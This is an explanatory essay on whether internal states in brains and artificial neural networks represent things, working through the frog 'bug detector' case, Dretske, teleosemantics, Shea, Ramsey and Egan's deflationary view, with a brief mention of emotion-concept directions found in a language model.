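# Are learned internal representations causes of behaviour or tools of interpretation? Brains and artificial neural networks compared

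## What it means to say that an internal state represents something

In neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that is about something, usually something outside the system. Neuroscientists say that place cells, neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular place, represent the rat's location. Machine-learning researchers make similar claims about artificial networks. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that certain directions in the internal activity of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm, and causally influence what the model writes.

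Each of these claims combines a statement about how a system works with a statement about what its internal state means. The first is that some cells or numbers take certain values in certain circumstances, and that other things happen as a result. Experimenters can check this with electrodes or a computer. The second is that the state is about a place, or about desperation, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that. Some take it to be a plain fact about the rat or the network. Others think it is a description that investigators find helpful, and that a different investigator might reasonably replace. Still others think that much of cognition needs no representations at all.

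### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever researchers measure inside a system, before anyone decides whether it represents anything. In a brain, this might be the firing of a group of neurons or the signal a scanner picks up from a small block of tissue.

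An artificial neural network's internal states are its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input. A layer is one stage of the network's calculation. It takes a list of numbers from earlier in the calculation, combines them according to settings fixed during training, and produces a new list. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in that space. For example, the activations for one sentence may lie further along the "desperate" direction than those for another. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

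Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that carries the content, such as neural firing in a brain or activations in an artificial network. The content is what the representation is about, or what it represents as being the case. A representation can be about something that doesn't exist. For example, the introduction to *Locating representations in the brain*, a collection of philosophical papers, points out that a person can think about the Tooth Fairy.

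A state misrepresents when its content does not match how things are, as when a walker sees a twig and takes it for a snake. Any theory of representation has to allow for this, and simple theories tend not to. The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the problem with a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp put a viewer into the same state. On the toy theory, that state must mean "red, or white under a red lamp", so the viewer is right both times, even when mistaking the white wall for a red one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the content contains an "or".

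### The frog's "bug perceivers"

The standard example is a study of frogs, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects over the inside of a hemisphere in front of the frog. They sorted the fibres into four main groups by what made them fire, and named one group "net convexity detectors".

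A fibre in this group fires when a small dark object enters its receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which it responds, and keeps firing if the object stops there. A straight edge does not make it fire. When the experimenters moved a dark square eight degrees wide through a field of about seven degrees, the fibre did not respond if a side entered first but responded well if a corner did. It barely responded to objects lighter than the background. The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

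Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But they also knew that frogs easily make mistakes. A frog will leap at anything of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, including a dangling bit of meat, and it will starve when surrounded by food that does not move.

In a frog's normal surroundings, small dark moving things are often flies, and flies are food, so the fibre's firing could be taken to represent any of the three. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, notes that all three correlate with the frog's internal state, and thinks that a theorist may choose among them according to what needs explaining. The choice determines what counts as a mistake. When the fibre fires at an experimenter's black disc, it misrepresents the disc if the content is "fly" or "food". If the content is "small dark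 moving thing", the firing is correct and any mistake comes later, when the frog snaps. When the fibre fires at a poisoned fly, "fly" is correct but "food" is not.

The 1959 recordings do not support one label over the others. Lettvin and colleagues had a rule for naming fibres. They found the quality that excited a fibre most and took the fibre to measure how much of that quality was present. Applied strictly, the rule gives something close to "small dark thing moving in jerks", so "bug" goes further than the rule allows. But the rule is a convention, and a theorist who thinks content depends on what the response does for the frog will want a different one. Philosophers use the term "content indeterminacy" for cases where the facts about a system support several incompatible contents equally well. Baker and colleagues describe the debate between "frog food" and "small moving objects" as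 ongoing.

### Four questions in one dispute

When two people disagree about whether the frog's fibre represents flies, they may be disagreeing about any of these:

1. Does the state carry information about X?
2. Does the system use the state?
3. Does the state have one content, whatever anyone's interests?
4. Does its having that content explain anything that its physical properties do not?

Carrying information is the least demanding condition for representation. A state carries information about X when the two are statistically dependent, as heart rate is on excitement, or the number of rings in a tree stump is on the tree's age. The frog's fibre carries information about flies, food and small dark moving things, so this condition can't be used to choose among those labels.

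Whether a system uses an internal state depends on the state's effects. The 1959 experiments recorded from motionless frogs, so they could not establish how the firing affected the frogs' behaviour. That requires other evidence. Baker and colleagues treat it as settled that the optic tectum, the part of the frog's brain where these fibres end, mediates prey capture.

Even a complete account of effects would not settle whether a frog's internal state represents "fly" or "food". That choice belongs to the question about a single content. The question about explanation arises even after someone has made the choice. With a full record of every connection and electrical pulse between a frog's eye and its tongue, a physiologist could predict each snap without mentioning flies, so it is fair to ask what the word "fly" would add.

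Answering yes to one question does not establish a yes to the next, although researchers often move between them in published work without saying so. If changing a state changes what an animal or a network does, the experimenter has good evidence that the animal or network uses that state, but still needs separate evidence that the state represents what its label says.

### Information, usability and use

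Baker and colleagues sort scientific practice into three levels by how much a researcher demands before calling something a representation. They think the levels suit different research projects and do not rank them. Their example is a rat looking for food in a maze.

At Level 1, which treats representations as information, an internal state represents any feature of the world on which it statistically depends. If a pattern of firing in the rat's brain varies with the texture of the maze walls, it represents wall texture, whether or not texture matters to the rat.

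Level 2, representations as usable, also considers the system's goals and the format of the information. Wall texture does not help a rat find its way along corridors, so a researcher has reason to leave it out, but it becomes useful if the rat has to find a good place to climb out. Format matters because information can be present but hard for later processing to read. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but it is so tangled that the brain has to process it further before a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of the signals, can recover the object's identity.

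At Level 3, representations as used, the state must affect something downstream, meaning later in the chain from input to behaviour. Researchers at this level would not count a state in a rat's brain as a representation if no other part of the brain drew on it, even if it carried relevant information in a perfectly readable format.

Cases of error show how the levels differ. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, so that the person reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. But the person's internal states depend on the visible scene as closely as anyone else's, so a Level 1 researcher has no reason, based on information alone, to speak of misrepresentation.

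Level 2 can accommodate error, but only relative to a task that the researcher supplies. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an outlet produces the same activity as a real face in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Judged by the information it carries, that activity means "face or outlet" and is never wrong. If the region's task is to identify other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. A researcher who describes the task differently will find different mistakes, and Level 2 provides no way to settle which description is right. The same problem arises for the frog, whose task could be described as "catch food" or "strike at small moving things".

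At Level 3, the researcher starts from an actual error, such as a hand closing on empty air, and looks for the internal state that had the same effect it would have had if an object had been there. This also gives a better explanation of the prism glasses case, in which the information about location is largely intact but later processing misuses it. The causal facts still do not determine what a state represents. A stroke can change how a frog catches prey without representing anything, whereas stimulating the right neurons might make the frog snap at a hallucinated worm. Both cause the frog's behaviour, so distinguishing them requires assumptions about what the system is for. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that a learner has memorised by sound but does not yet understand.

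Baker and colleagues conclude that, with so many legitimate notions of representation, the question of which one is *really* representation loses its force in neuroscience. That seems right about the word, but it doesn't settle what the frog's fibre represents. Two researchers can agree to work at Level 3 and on every effect of the fibre's firing, and still disagree about whether the firing represents "fly" or "food".

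### What counts as a cause

"Use" in this sense is causal, so it needs a definition of causation that separates causes from mere correlates. The usual choice is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. On this account, X causes Y if, in the circumstances of interest, some intervention on X changes Y.

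The encyclopedia's example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. Moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set instead of observed:

P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The size of X's effect on Y is how much Y differs when an intervention sets X to one value rather than another, with the background circumstances held the same.

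Woodward counts a change to X as an intervention for testing whether X causes Y only if it meets four conditions. It must take over X completely, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a pill does when patients recover through the placebo effect and not because of the drug. It must not result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. Because these conditions use causal language, they do not reduce causation to anything simpler. The account still does not assume that X causes Y, because none of the conditions requires knowing beforehand whether it does.

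The frog's fibre fires whenever the frog snaps, but this correlation, like a barometer's with the weather, doesn't show that the firing causes the snap. The fly might cause both through separate pathways. To test this, an experimenter would make the fibre fire with no fly present, without directly changing anything else. If the frog snapped, the firing would be a cause of the snap. The experiment would fail in the same way as the placebo trial if current leaked from the electrode into a muscle, because the current could then produce the snap without the fibre. The account also counts absences as causes, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant that dies. So if making the fibre fire would have made the frog eat, the fibre's silence is one of the causes when a frog starves beside motionless flies.

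The result of this experiment would be the same whether the experimenter labelled the same firing "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A successful intervention establishes that the vehicle (the firing) is a cause. It does not settle whether the content (what the firing represents) also has a causal role, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Four positions

Realism about content is the view that states have their contents whatever anyone's explanatory interests. Pragmatism about content is the view that investigators assign contents partly because doing so serves their purposes. Some pragmatists extend the view to vehicles, and hold that purposes also help to decide which activity counts as one state. Anti-representationalism is the view that much or all cognition is better explained without representations. Their typical answers to the four questions are these:

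| Position | Does the state carry information? | Does the system use it? | Does it have one content, whatever anyone's interests? | Does the content explain anything extra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist about content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pragmatist about content only | Yes | Yes | No: the facts narrow the choice and purposes complete it | No: the causal theory does the explaining |
| Pragmatist about vehicles as well | Yes, once investigators have settled what counts as the state | Yes, on the same condition | No | Only relative to an investigator's project |
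| Anti-representationalist | Often | Often, as one link in a causal chain | No: much or all cognition has no content | No |

Most of the disagreement concerns the last two columns. Many realists tie content to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which what a state is about depends at least partly on the function of some part of the system. For the last column, *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of brain research.

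Egan is the best-known pragmatist about content only. She takes the vehicles and their causal organisation to be real, and treats content as a "gloss", an informal description added to a purely causal theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that anyone can be a pragmatist about content alone. Neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with what they already take to be the content, such as a feature of the stimulus. In the process, they may change their minds about whether the vehicle is a single cell or a population, or whether the rate or the timing of firing matters. If content guides the choice of vehicle, pragmatism about content may extend to vehicles. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts more generally that the position is stable, because under pressure it threatens to collapse into a rival, such as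 the view that there is no content or the view that natural facts fix it.

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that treating content as a convenient label removes the main reason for positing representations. Anti-representationalists welcome this kind of argument, and they support their own view with examples like catching a ball. A fielder could compute where the ball will land and go there. But the fielder could also reach the right place without representing it, by running so that the ball always appears to move at a constant speed.

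Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts that researchers need to correlate neural activity with features of the world, and counts those relations as part of the causal theory. She says that she and the realists disagree about whether such objective facts fully determine a state's content or whether the theorist's goals must also help determine it. In the frog's case, those goals would be needed to choose between fly, food and small dark moving thing as the content.

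## Arguments that content is a real property with causal work to do

Realists about content must explain how a state's content could affect what happens next, since a physiologist could predict a frog's snap without mentioning flies. Artificial networks pose the same problem, because each layer's activations affect the next only through arithmetic.

To illustrate the difficulty of giving meaning a causal role, the philosopher Fred Dretske described a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would break just the same if they were nonsense. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* recounts that he thought beliefs and desires must be different, and that any theory on which their meaning is causally irrelevant could "be rejected at the outset". *It Is What You Think* compares content to money. A shopkeeper accepts a genuine $20 bill because of how it looks,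 and would accept a good forgery too. The bill is genuine because of where it came from, which plays no part in the sale. The content of a brain state likewise seems to depend on relations to things outside the head, but a neuron responds only to the pulses that reach it. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem, because a complete physical explanation seems to leave no room for another.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

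Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that content explains how a system came to be wired as it is. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce the idea with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Dretske calls the rising temperature the triggering cause. It does not explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The structuring cause is whatever led to that wiring. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out, or did it as a joke.

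He then applied the distinction to a rat that learns to press a lever for food when a light is on. F stands for the light being on, C for a state in the rat's brain, and M for the movement of its paw.

1. Behaviour is the whole process of C causing M. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything.
2. C indicates F, which means that C occurs only when F does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the strict form: P(F | C) = 1, given certain fixed background conditions. Indication cannot be mistaken, so it is not yet representation.
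3. At first C does not cause M. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C begins to cause M.
4. This link forms because C indicates F. Pressing pays only when the light is on, so a state that came and went regardless of the light would not have gained control of the paw.
5. C now has the function of indicating F, and for Dretske that is what it takes to represent F. If C later occurs in the dark, it fails at its function and so misrepresents.

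On this account, the light triggers today's press, and the fact that C indicated the light explains why C leads to pressing at all.

Lockery and Stich checked Dretske's scheme against experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons, each responsive to touch on one region of the siphon, connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. That neuron then produced a stronger withdrawal, but a siphon neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. Later studies located the change at the connection between sensory and motor neuron. Lockery and Stich think this fits the scheme well. Learning strengthened an existing connection instead of building a new one, but they think this doesn't matter, because the question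 is why this neuron's connection changed and not its neighbour's.

The slug's learning mechanism also has to register little of the outside world. The connection grows stronger when the neuron fires at the right time relative to the shock. Outside the laboratory, the neuron fires at useful times because it indicates touch, but the change at the connection depends on the timing. Ludwig makes a similar objection to Dretske's account of desire, which identifies a desire with a tendency to build links that bring a certain reward. Ludwig argues that such a tendency is sensitive only to stimuli at the body's surface, whatever distant state of affairs they come from.

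### Does the present wiring do all the present work?

Once the link exists, C moves the paw whether or not C ever indicated anything. Ludwig argues from the order of events. C first indicates F, then comes to cause M, and only after that has the function of indicating F. Dretske defines the content as this function, so the content comes too late to explain why C causes M. The earlier indication explains it instead. A defender could reply that citing the content is a way of pointing to the earlier indication, but Ludwig asks why we would not then cite the indication directly.

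Other critics wanted content to have a role in each particular movement. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), their common complaint was that Dretske had explained only why a type of state causes a type of movement. Ludwig adds that many beliefs have no characteristic movement, which makes learning to press a lever a poor model for them. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back, or plot against you, depending on what else they believe and want.

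The interventionist account of causation helps to show which part of Dretske's claim holds. If an experimenter had scrambled the rat's vision during training, so that C no longer went with the light, C would not have gained control of the paw. Past indication is therefore a cause of the present wiring, and a wiring diagram leaves it out. Lockery and Stich make the same point by arguing that a full account of the circuits will not explain why one rat presses when the light comes on and its identical twin does not, because that explanation requires the rats' histories. But if a surgeon could copy the trained rat's wiring into the untrained twin, the twin would press too, without that history. Given the wiring, the history makes no further difference to the press. Dretske found a causal role for a relation between brain and world, but the relation has its effect during training, before the behaviour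 that most people wanted explained.

Dretske's account also has trouble determining what an internal state represents. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) describes the circuit behind the rat's cage. When the experimenter closes switch A, the light comes on and switch B closes, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C then indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed, that pressing the lever will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Dretske says that C represents whichever of these it has the function of indicating, but Stich does not see how the notion of function picks one.

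Lockery and Stich show a problem with each choice, using Dretske's example of a bird that has learned to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. The bird also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. By Dretske's rule, C should represent only the noxious monarchs, since the bird learned from those. But by the same rule, if a rat gets food on only some of the trials in which a light flashes, it would represent only the rewarded flashes, though nothing in the rat can tell them from the others. If C instead represents everything that triggers it, the disjunction problem returns, because C then means "monarch or viceroy" and the bird can never misrepresent what it sees.

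### Millikan and Neander on the frog

Dretske's theory belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie content to function. The best-known versions explain functions by evolution. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that stops still has that function, so we say it has failed. These theories treat misrepresentation as the same kind of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such "norms" of function are descriptive, meaning that they concern what a part was selected to do and don't depend on anyone's approval.

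Ruth Millikan holds that whatever uses a signal determines its content. *Teleosemantics* illustrates her view with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so each call means that the corresponding predator is near. In a frog, the retina and its fibres produce the signal, and the mechanism that fires the tongue uses it. Past snaps helped frogs when they caught food, so the signal's content is roughly "frog food".

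Karen Neander instead based content on the function of the system that produces the representation. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain features, which must be able to affect it. An object's size, darkness and motion affect the retina, but its nutritional value does not. So on her view the fibre represents a small dark moving thing, and it misrepresents only when the visual system malfunctions, as when a sick frog's detector responds to a snail.

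Millikan and Neander can agree on the entire history of frogs and still disagree about content, because ancestral frogs fed themselves by responding to small dark moving things, and that history includes both the feeding and the responding. Neander's content suits a physiologist who wants to know how the retina picks out its targets, while Millikan's suits a biologist who wants to know why snapping has lasted. A realist needs a reason to prefer one content that doesn't depend on the interests of these two scientists. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to supply such a reason since the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the objection in 1990, and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing.

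Appealing to evolution instead of learning doesn't answer Ludwig either, because selection explains why frogs have this wiring, while the wiring produces the snap. This appeal also commits these theorists to denying content to a creature formed by accident, with no history, such as the philosophers' Swampman.

### Shea: content explains success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea instead uses content to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. Burnston sets out the theory's main parts in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* before criticising one of them.

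A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly across a range of circumstances, and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. Learning on the spot is enough. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* (2020) notes that an outcome can also become stable by helping the creature to persist, and that deliberate design can replace stabilisation. An exploitable relation is a relation between an internal state and the world that helps with the task. It may be a correlation or a match between two structures. The system must also carry out an algorithm, a series of steps in which the internal states interact in ways that suit those relations.

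A rat can find its way to food from several starting points and take another corridor when an experimenter blocks the usual one. Reaching food is its task function because the rat does so robustly and the food has reinforced the search. Some of its neurons fire in a pattern that correlates with its location, and later processing uses that pattern to select a turn. On most runs, the pattern matches the rat's position and the turn leads towards the food. When the pattern is instead the one for a different corner, the same processing selects a turn that would have been correct there, and the rat ends up at a wall.

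Neural events cause the turn on both runs. But a description of those events that leaves out the maze cannot explain why only one run ended in food, or why quite different sequences of movements keep ending in the same place. The match or mismatch between the neural pattern and the rat's position explains both, and Shea takes this to be correct or incorrect representation. Success is a relation between the rat and its surroundings, so an explanation of it has to include the surroundings. The exclusion problem has less force here than it did against Dretske, because the neural explanation of the turn was never a complete explanation of the success.

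An opponent could accept all of this without using the word "represents". The pattern usually correlates with the rat's position but does not on this run, and that seems enough to explain the behaviour. Shea replies that he is saying what representation consists in, and that this no more does away with representation than an explanation in terms of H2O does away with water. Egan disputes that such relations determine content. Shea himself allows some indeterminacy when the system's organisation favours no single description and several would explain the behaviour equally well.

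### Burnston's objection about vehicles

Shea expects different contents to occur at different steps of his algorithm. Burnston takes this to require that each content have its own part of the brain or its own moment, and that causal links between the parts mirror the algorithm's steps. He thinks recordings from the front of the brain are evidence against this arrangement.

His main case is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour. They answered by looking left or right. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, so the researchers analysed the population as a whole. They used principal components analysis, which finds the few patterns of joint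 activity that account for most of the variation among many cells. They kept twelve such patterns, and within them found a direction for each of the four variables. When the monkeys had to judge motion, both motion and colour shifted the population's activity, but only motion pushed it consistently along the direction for choice. When they had to judge colour, only colour did this.

Shea reads these results as showing one vehicle for the cue and another that carries both motion and colour. Burnston asks why there aren't three vehicles, or only one. Every cell contributes to every measurement, and the population's state has a position along all four directions at every moment, so the contents can't be separated by where or when they are carried.

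In a second case, monkeys chose between rewards, and cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, appeared to represent the value of the chosen option. This looked like the output of a final stage of comparison. But activity across the whole population rose faster on high-value trials, and once Hunt and colleagues allowed for the speed of that rise, they found that the correlation with chosen value explained nothing further about the cells. The apparent representation may have been a by-product of how quickly the decision was made.

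Burnston remains a realist of a limited kind. He counts two vehicles as distinct if variation in their contents has different effects on the system's activity and those effects serve the task. A vehicle can then be a direction in the activity of a whole population, with every cell belonging to several vehicles at once. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also directions in a whole layer's activity, so Shea's theory needs an amendment like this to cover artificial networks. The causal part of Burnston's case is weaker for the monkeys than it may look, because the recordings show only how activity varied. The evidence about effects comes from an artificial network that Mante and colleagues trained on the same task and then disturbed with brief pulses of input. A pulse of motion in the motion setting moved the network to a new point on its path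 to a choice, but in the colour setting the network returned to where it had been.

### Similarity as a cause

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) makes the strongest causal claim in this debate, which is that when an animal uses an inner map, the degree of similarity between map and territory causes the animal's success. The similarity is structural, meaning that relations among the parts of the map match relations among the parts of the territory. When a rat is in a maze, for example, place cells for nearby locations tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing resembles the maze's layout.

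They apply Woodward's test for causes. If similarity causes success, changing the degree of similarity should change the rate of success in the same direction. They imagine an experiment in which someone distorts the joint firing of a rat's place cells by a set amount and measures how much worse the rat becomes at finding food. They expect the relation to hold only within limits, because an extremely detailed map would be slow to use, and one fitted too closely to past experience would predict badly.

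An invented example makes the claim concrete. A maze has ten junctions. Each run takes the rat through two of them, picked at random, and the rat reaches the food only if its map has both in the right place. If m junctions on the map are out of place, then

success rate = (10 − m)/10 × (9 − m)/9

The rat always succeeds with a map that misplaces no junctions. It succeeds on 62% of runs with a map that misplaces two, and on 22% with a map that misplaces five. Now suppose that builders move five junctions in the maze to exactly where the worst map has them, and that the two errors on the middle map are among those five.

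| Junctions moved on the map | Success in the original maze | Success in the rebuilt maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 62% | 47% |
| 5 | 22% | 100% |

The rebuilt maze bears on the objection that the altered map, the vehicle, may have done all the causing, since nobody can change a similarity without changing one of the two similar things. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that changing the map changes what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. In the table, moving five junctions on the map ruins the rat's performance in one maze and perfects it in the other. Success therefore has no stable relation to the map alone, but it does have one to the number of mismatches between the map and the maze, since the same formula gives the results in both columns.

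This seems right, but a critic can say that the map and the maze are the two causes, and that "similarity" describes how they combine. The same could be said of a key that fits a lock. We can alter the fit only by filing the key or changing the lock, yet "it fits" is a good explanation of why the door opened. An experiment on rats could not settle whether this kind of fit is a further cause or just the pattern in which two causes work together.

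Two limits matter more for realism about content. First, the similarity between the map and the maze explains why the rat's turns succeed, but not why the rat makes them, because the map and the rest of the rat's brain still produce each attempted turn. Second, similarity alone does not make it a map of this maze, because it would resemble an identical maze next door just as closely. Something else, such as the rat's history or its use of the map, has to determine which maze the map is about.

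### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that philosophers have focused so much on what gives a state its content that they have neglected what makes it function as a representation. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how it represents something, rather than just playing some other causal role. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

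Many states in brains and artificial networks are called representations because they respond reliably to some stimulus and then affect other states. Ramsey calls these states receptors and thinks that most of them are only relays. A gun's firing pin passes on the effect of the trigger, but no one supposes that it represents the trigger. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, lists things that would count as representations by the receptor standard, including the frog's fly-detecting cells and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap. Ramsey considers Dretske's theory the most sophisticated defence of receptors but still rejects it, because a state may have its place in a circuit because it correlates with light and still act only as a relay. If he is right about the frog's cells, there is no need to decide whether they represent flies or food.

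Inner models pass Ramsey's test. When a system solves a problem by working on a model of it, parts of the model stand in for parts of the problem, and an explanation that left this out would not show how the system gets its answer. Ramsey found such models mainly in older theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. His doubts about artificial networks date from the 1980s, when he asked researchers how the internal nodes of their networks functioned as representations and they often replied, "what else could they be doing?"

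Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that the rat's map meets the challenge. The philosopher Morgan argues, against views like theirs, that inner maps are no different from detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the temperature changes, so its range of shapes also resembles the range of temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat does not need the resemblance. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33°C was closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, the thermostat would work as before, provided that each shape still switched the furnace correctly. A map with its places rearranged in that way would be useless. They add that a map can operate when its target is absent, whereas a relay operates only when something sets it off. Place cells sometimes fire in sequence while a rat is asleep or planning a route, and the sequences correspond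 to paths that the rat could take.

That evidence makes the rat's map a better candidate than the frog's fibre, but it matters whether the sequences guide the rat's choice, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski only presume. Philosophers remain split, according to Artiga (2026), between liberal views, on which detectors can be genuine representations, and stricter views that exclude them. Ward (2026) proposes that directive states, those that direct behaviour, are representations only if they are not tied to particular behaviours, so a state that could only ever produce one movement would not qualify. Akagi defends receptors by adding the condition that scientists ascribe representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This excludes the firing pin, but it makes the ascription depend partly on how scientists view the system, and a realist needs a condition that does not depend on how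 anyone views it.

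## Arguments that content is a tool of the person explaining

Frances Egan thinks that cognitive science can do without the condition that realists are looking for. Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives the three main claims of her 2025 book:

1. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
2. A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
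3. People always attribute content for some purpose.

The first claim rules out a natural relation that is enough to fix content, which Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea each tried to find. Under the third claim, a theorist still can't assign just any content. A theorist who said that some brain state represented the Dow Jones index would have to show that the state tracks the market, which it almost certainly wouldn't do unless the two were causally connected.

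### A device that adds

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, introduces the view with a device that adds two numbers. She describes it with two mappings. The realization function, f_R, groups the device's physical states into the states that matter for how it works. These are the vehicles. The interpretation function, f_I, assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if, whenever vehicles s₁ and s₂ cause vehicle s₃,

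f_I(s₃) = f_I(s₁) + f_I(s₂)

Suppose the vehicles are voltages, and f_I maps s volts to the number s. Inputs of 2 and 3 volts cause an output of 5 volts, so the device adds 2 and 3. But someone could instead interpret s volts as the number 2^s. With the same voltages, the same circuit then multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32.

Egan calls these numbers mathematical content, which she finds throughout neuroscience. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing takes in the light intensity at each point of an image, smooths out noise, and computes how quickly the intensity changes from place to place. In a theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If a hand is 10 cm to the right of the body's midline and 20 cm forward, and a cup is 25 cm right and 50 cm forward, the hand has to move 15 cm right and 30 cm forward. Egan sees little point in asking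 whether the neurons really represent these quantities. In her view, the description is justified if it captures how the states cause one another.

In the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) doubts that mathematical content deserves to be called content. Egan compares such content to measurement. An object at 20°C has no special relationship with the number 20, but the scale captures real relations among temperatures. Orlandi replies that a realist will still ask why the mapping predicts what the system does, and will answer that the system computes with states that have content. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff objects from the opposite direction in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*. He holds that talk of neural computation rests on idealised models, which makes realism about it hard to defend. Egan maintains that some physical systems literally compute.

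### What the gloss adds

A complete theory of how someone sees a cup needs both the mathematics and what Egan calls an ecological component. This component consists of facts about the organism's normal surroundings, including reliable correlations between internal states and things outside. For example, light intensity tends to change sharply at the edges of objects, so a system that finds sharp changes will usually find edges. In a world where most sharp changes came from shadows, the same computation would be a poor way to find objects.

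Egan thinks that the function computed, the algorithm, the physical states and these correlations are together enough to explain when the system succeeds and when it fails. For Egan, saying that a state "represents an edge" is a gloss on that theory. The gloss connects the mechanism to the ability that people wanted to explain, such as seeing where things are. It also lets them classify the system's runs as accurate or mistaken, and helps them keep track of changes inside it. Early in a project, a content can serve as a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

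The vehicles are still real, because these neural states would have the same effects if no theorist had ever interpreted them. Egan compares them to genes. Biologists group chemical structures by the proteins they help to produce, and ignore many of their other properties. In the same way, f_R groups neural states by what they do.

Egan says that content "doesn't causally explain anything". Dretske wanted a state's content to explain its role in the system, which Egan says reverses the order of explanation. Content looks like a cause because theorists choose contents that draw attention to causes. Calling the frog's signal "fly" emphasises what normally triggers it, while calling it "frog food" emphasises what the signal then does for the frog.

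### The frog again, and Shea's reply

On Egan's view, a theorist may say that the frog represents flies when studying its place in its habitat, food when studying its survival, and small dark moving things when studying its visual mechanism. The frog's success in feeding doesn't settle even the choice of "fly", because a detector of undetached fly parts would feed it just as well. Egan borrows the idea of undetached parts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. She thinks theorists say "fly" because their own language has a word for flies.

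Orlandi finds this argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive, and correctly points out that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide the matter. A realist could also accept that content is somewhat vague. But whether the frog has made a mistake about a black disc or a poisoned fly depends on which of the three candidate contents is right. If the content is vague enough to cover all three, there may be no fact about whether the frog is mistaken, and realists wanted content partly to explain mistakes.

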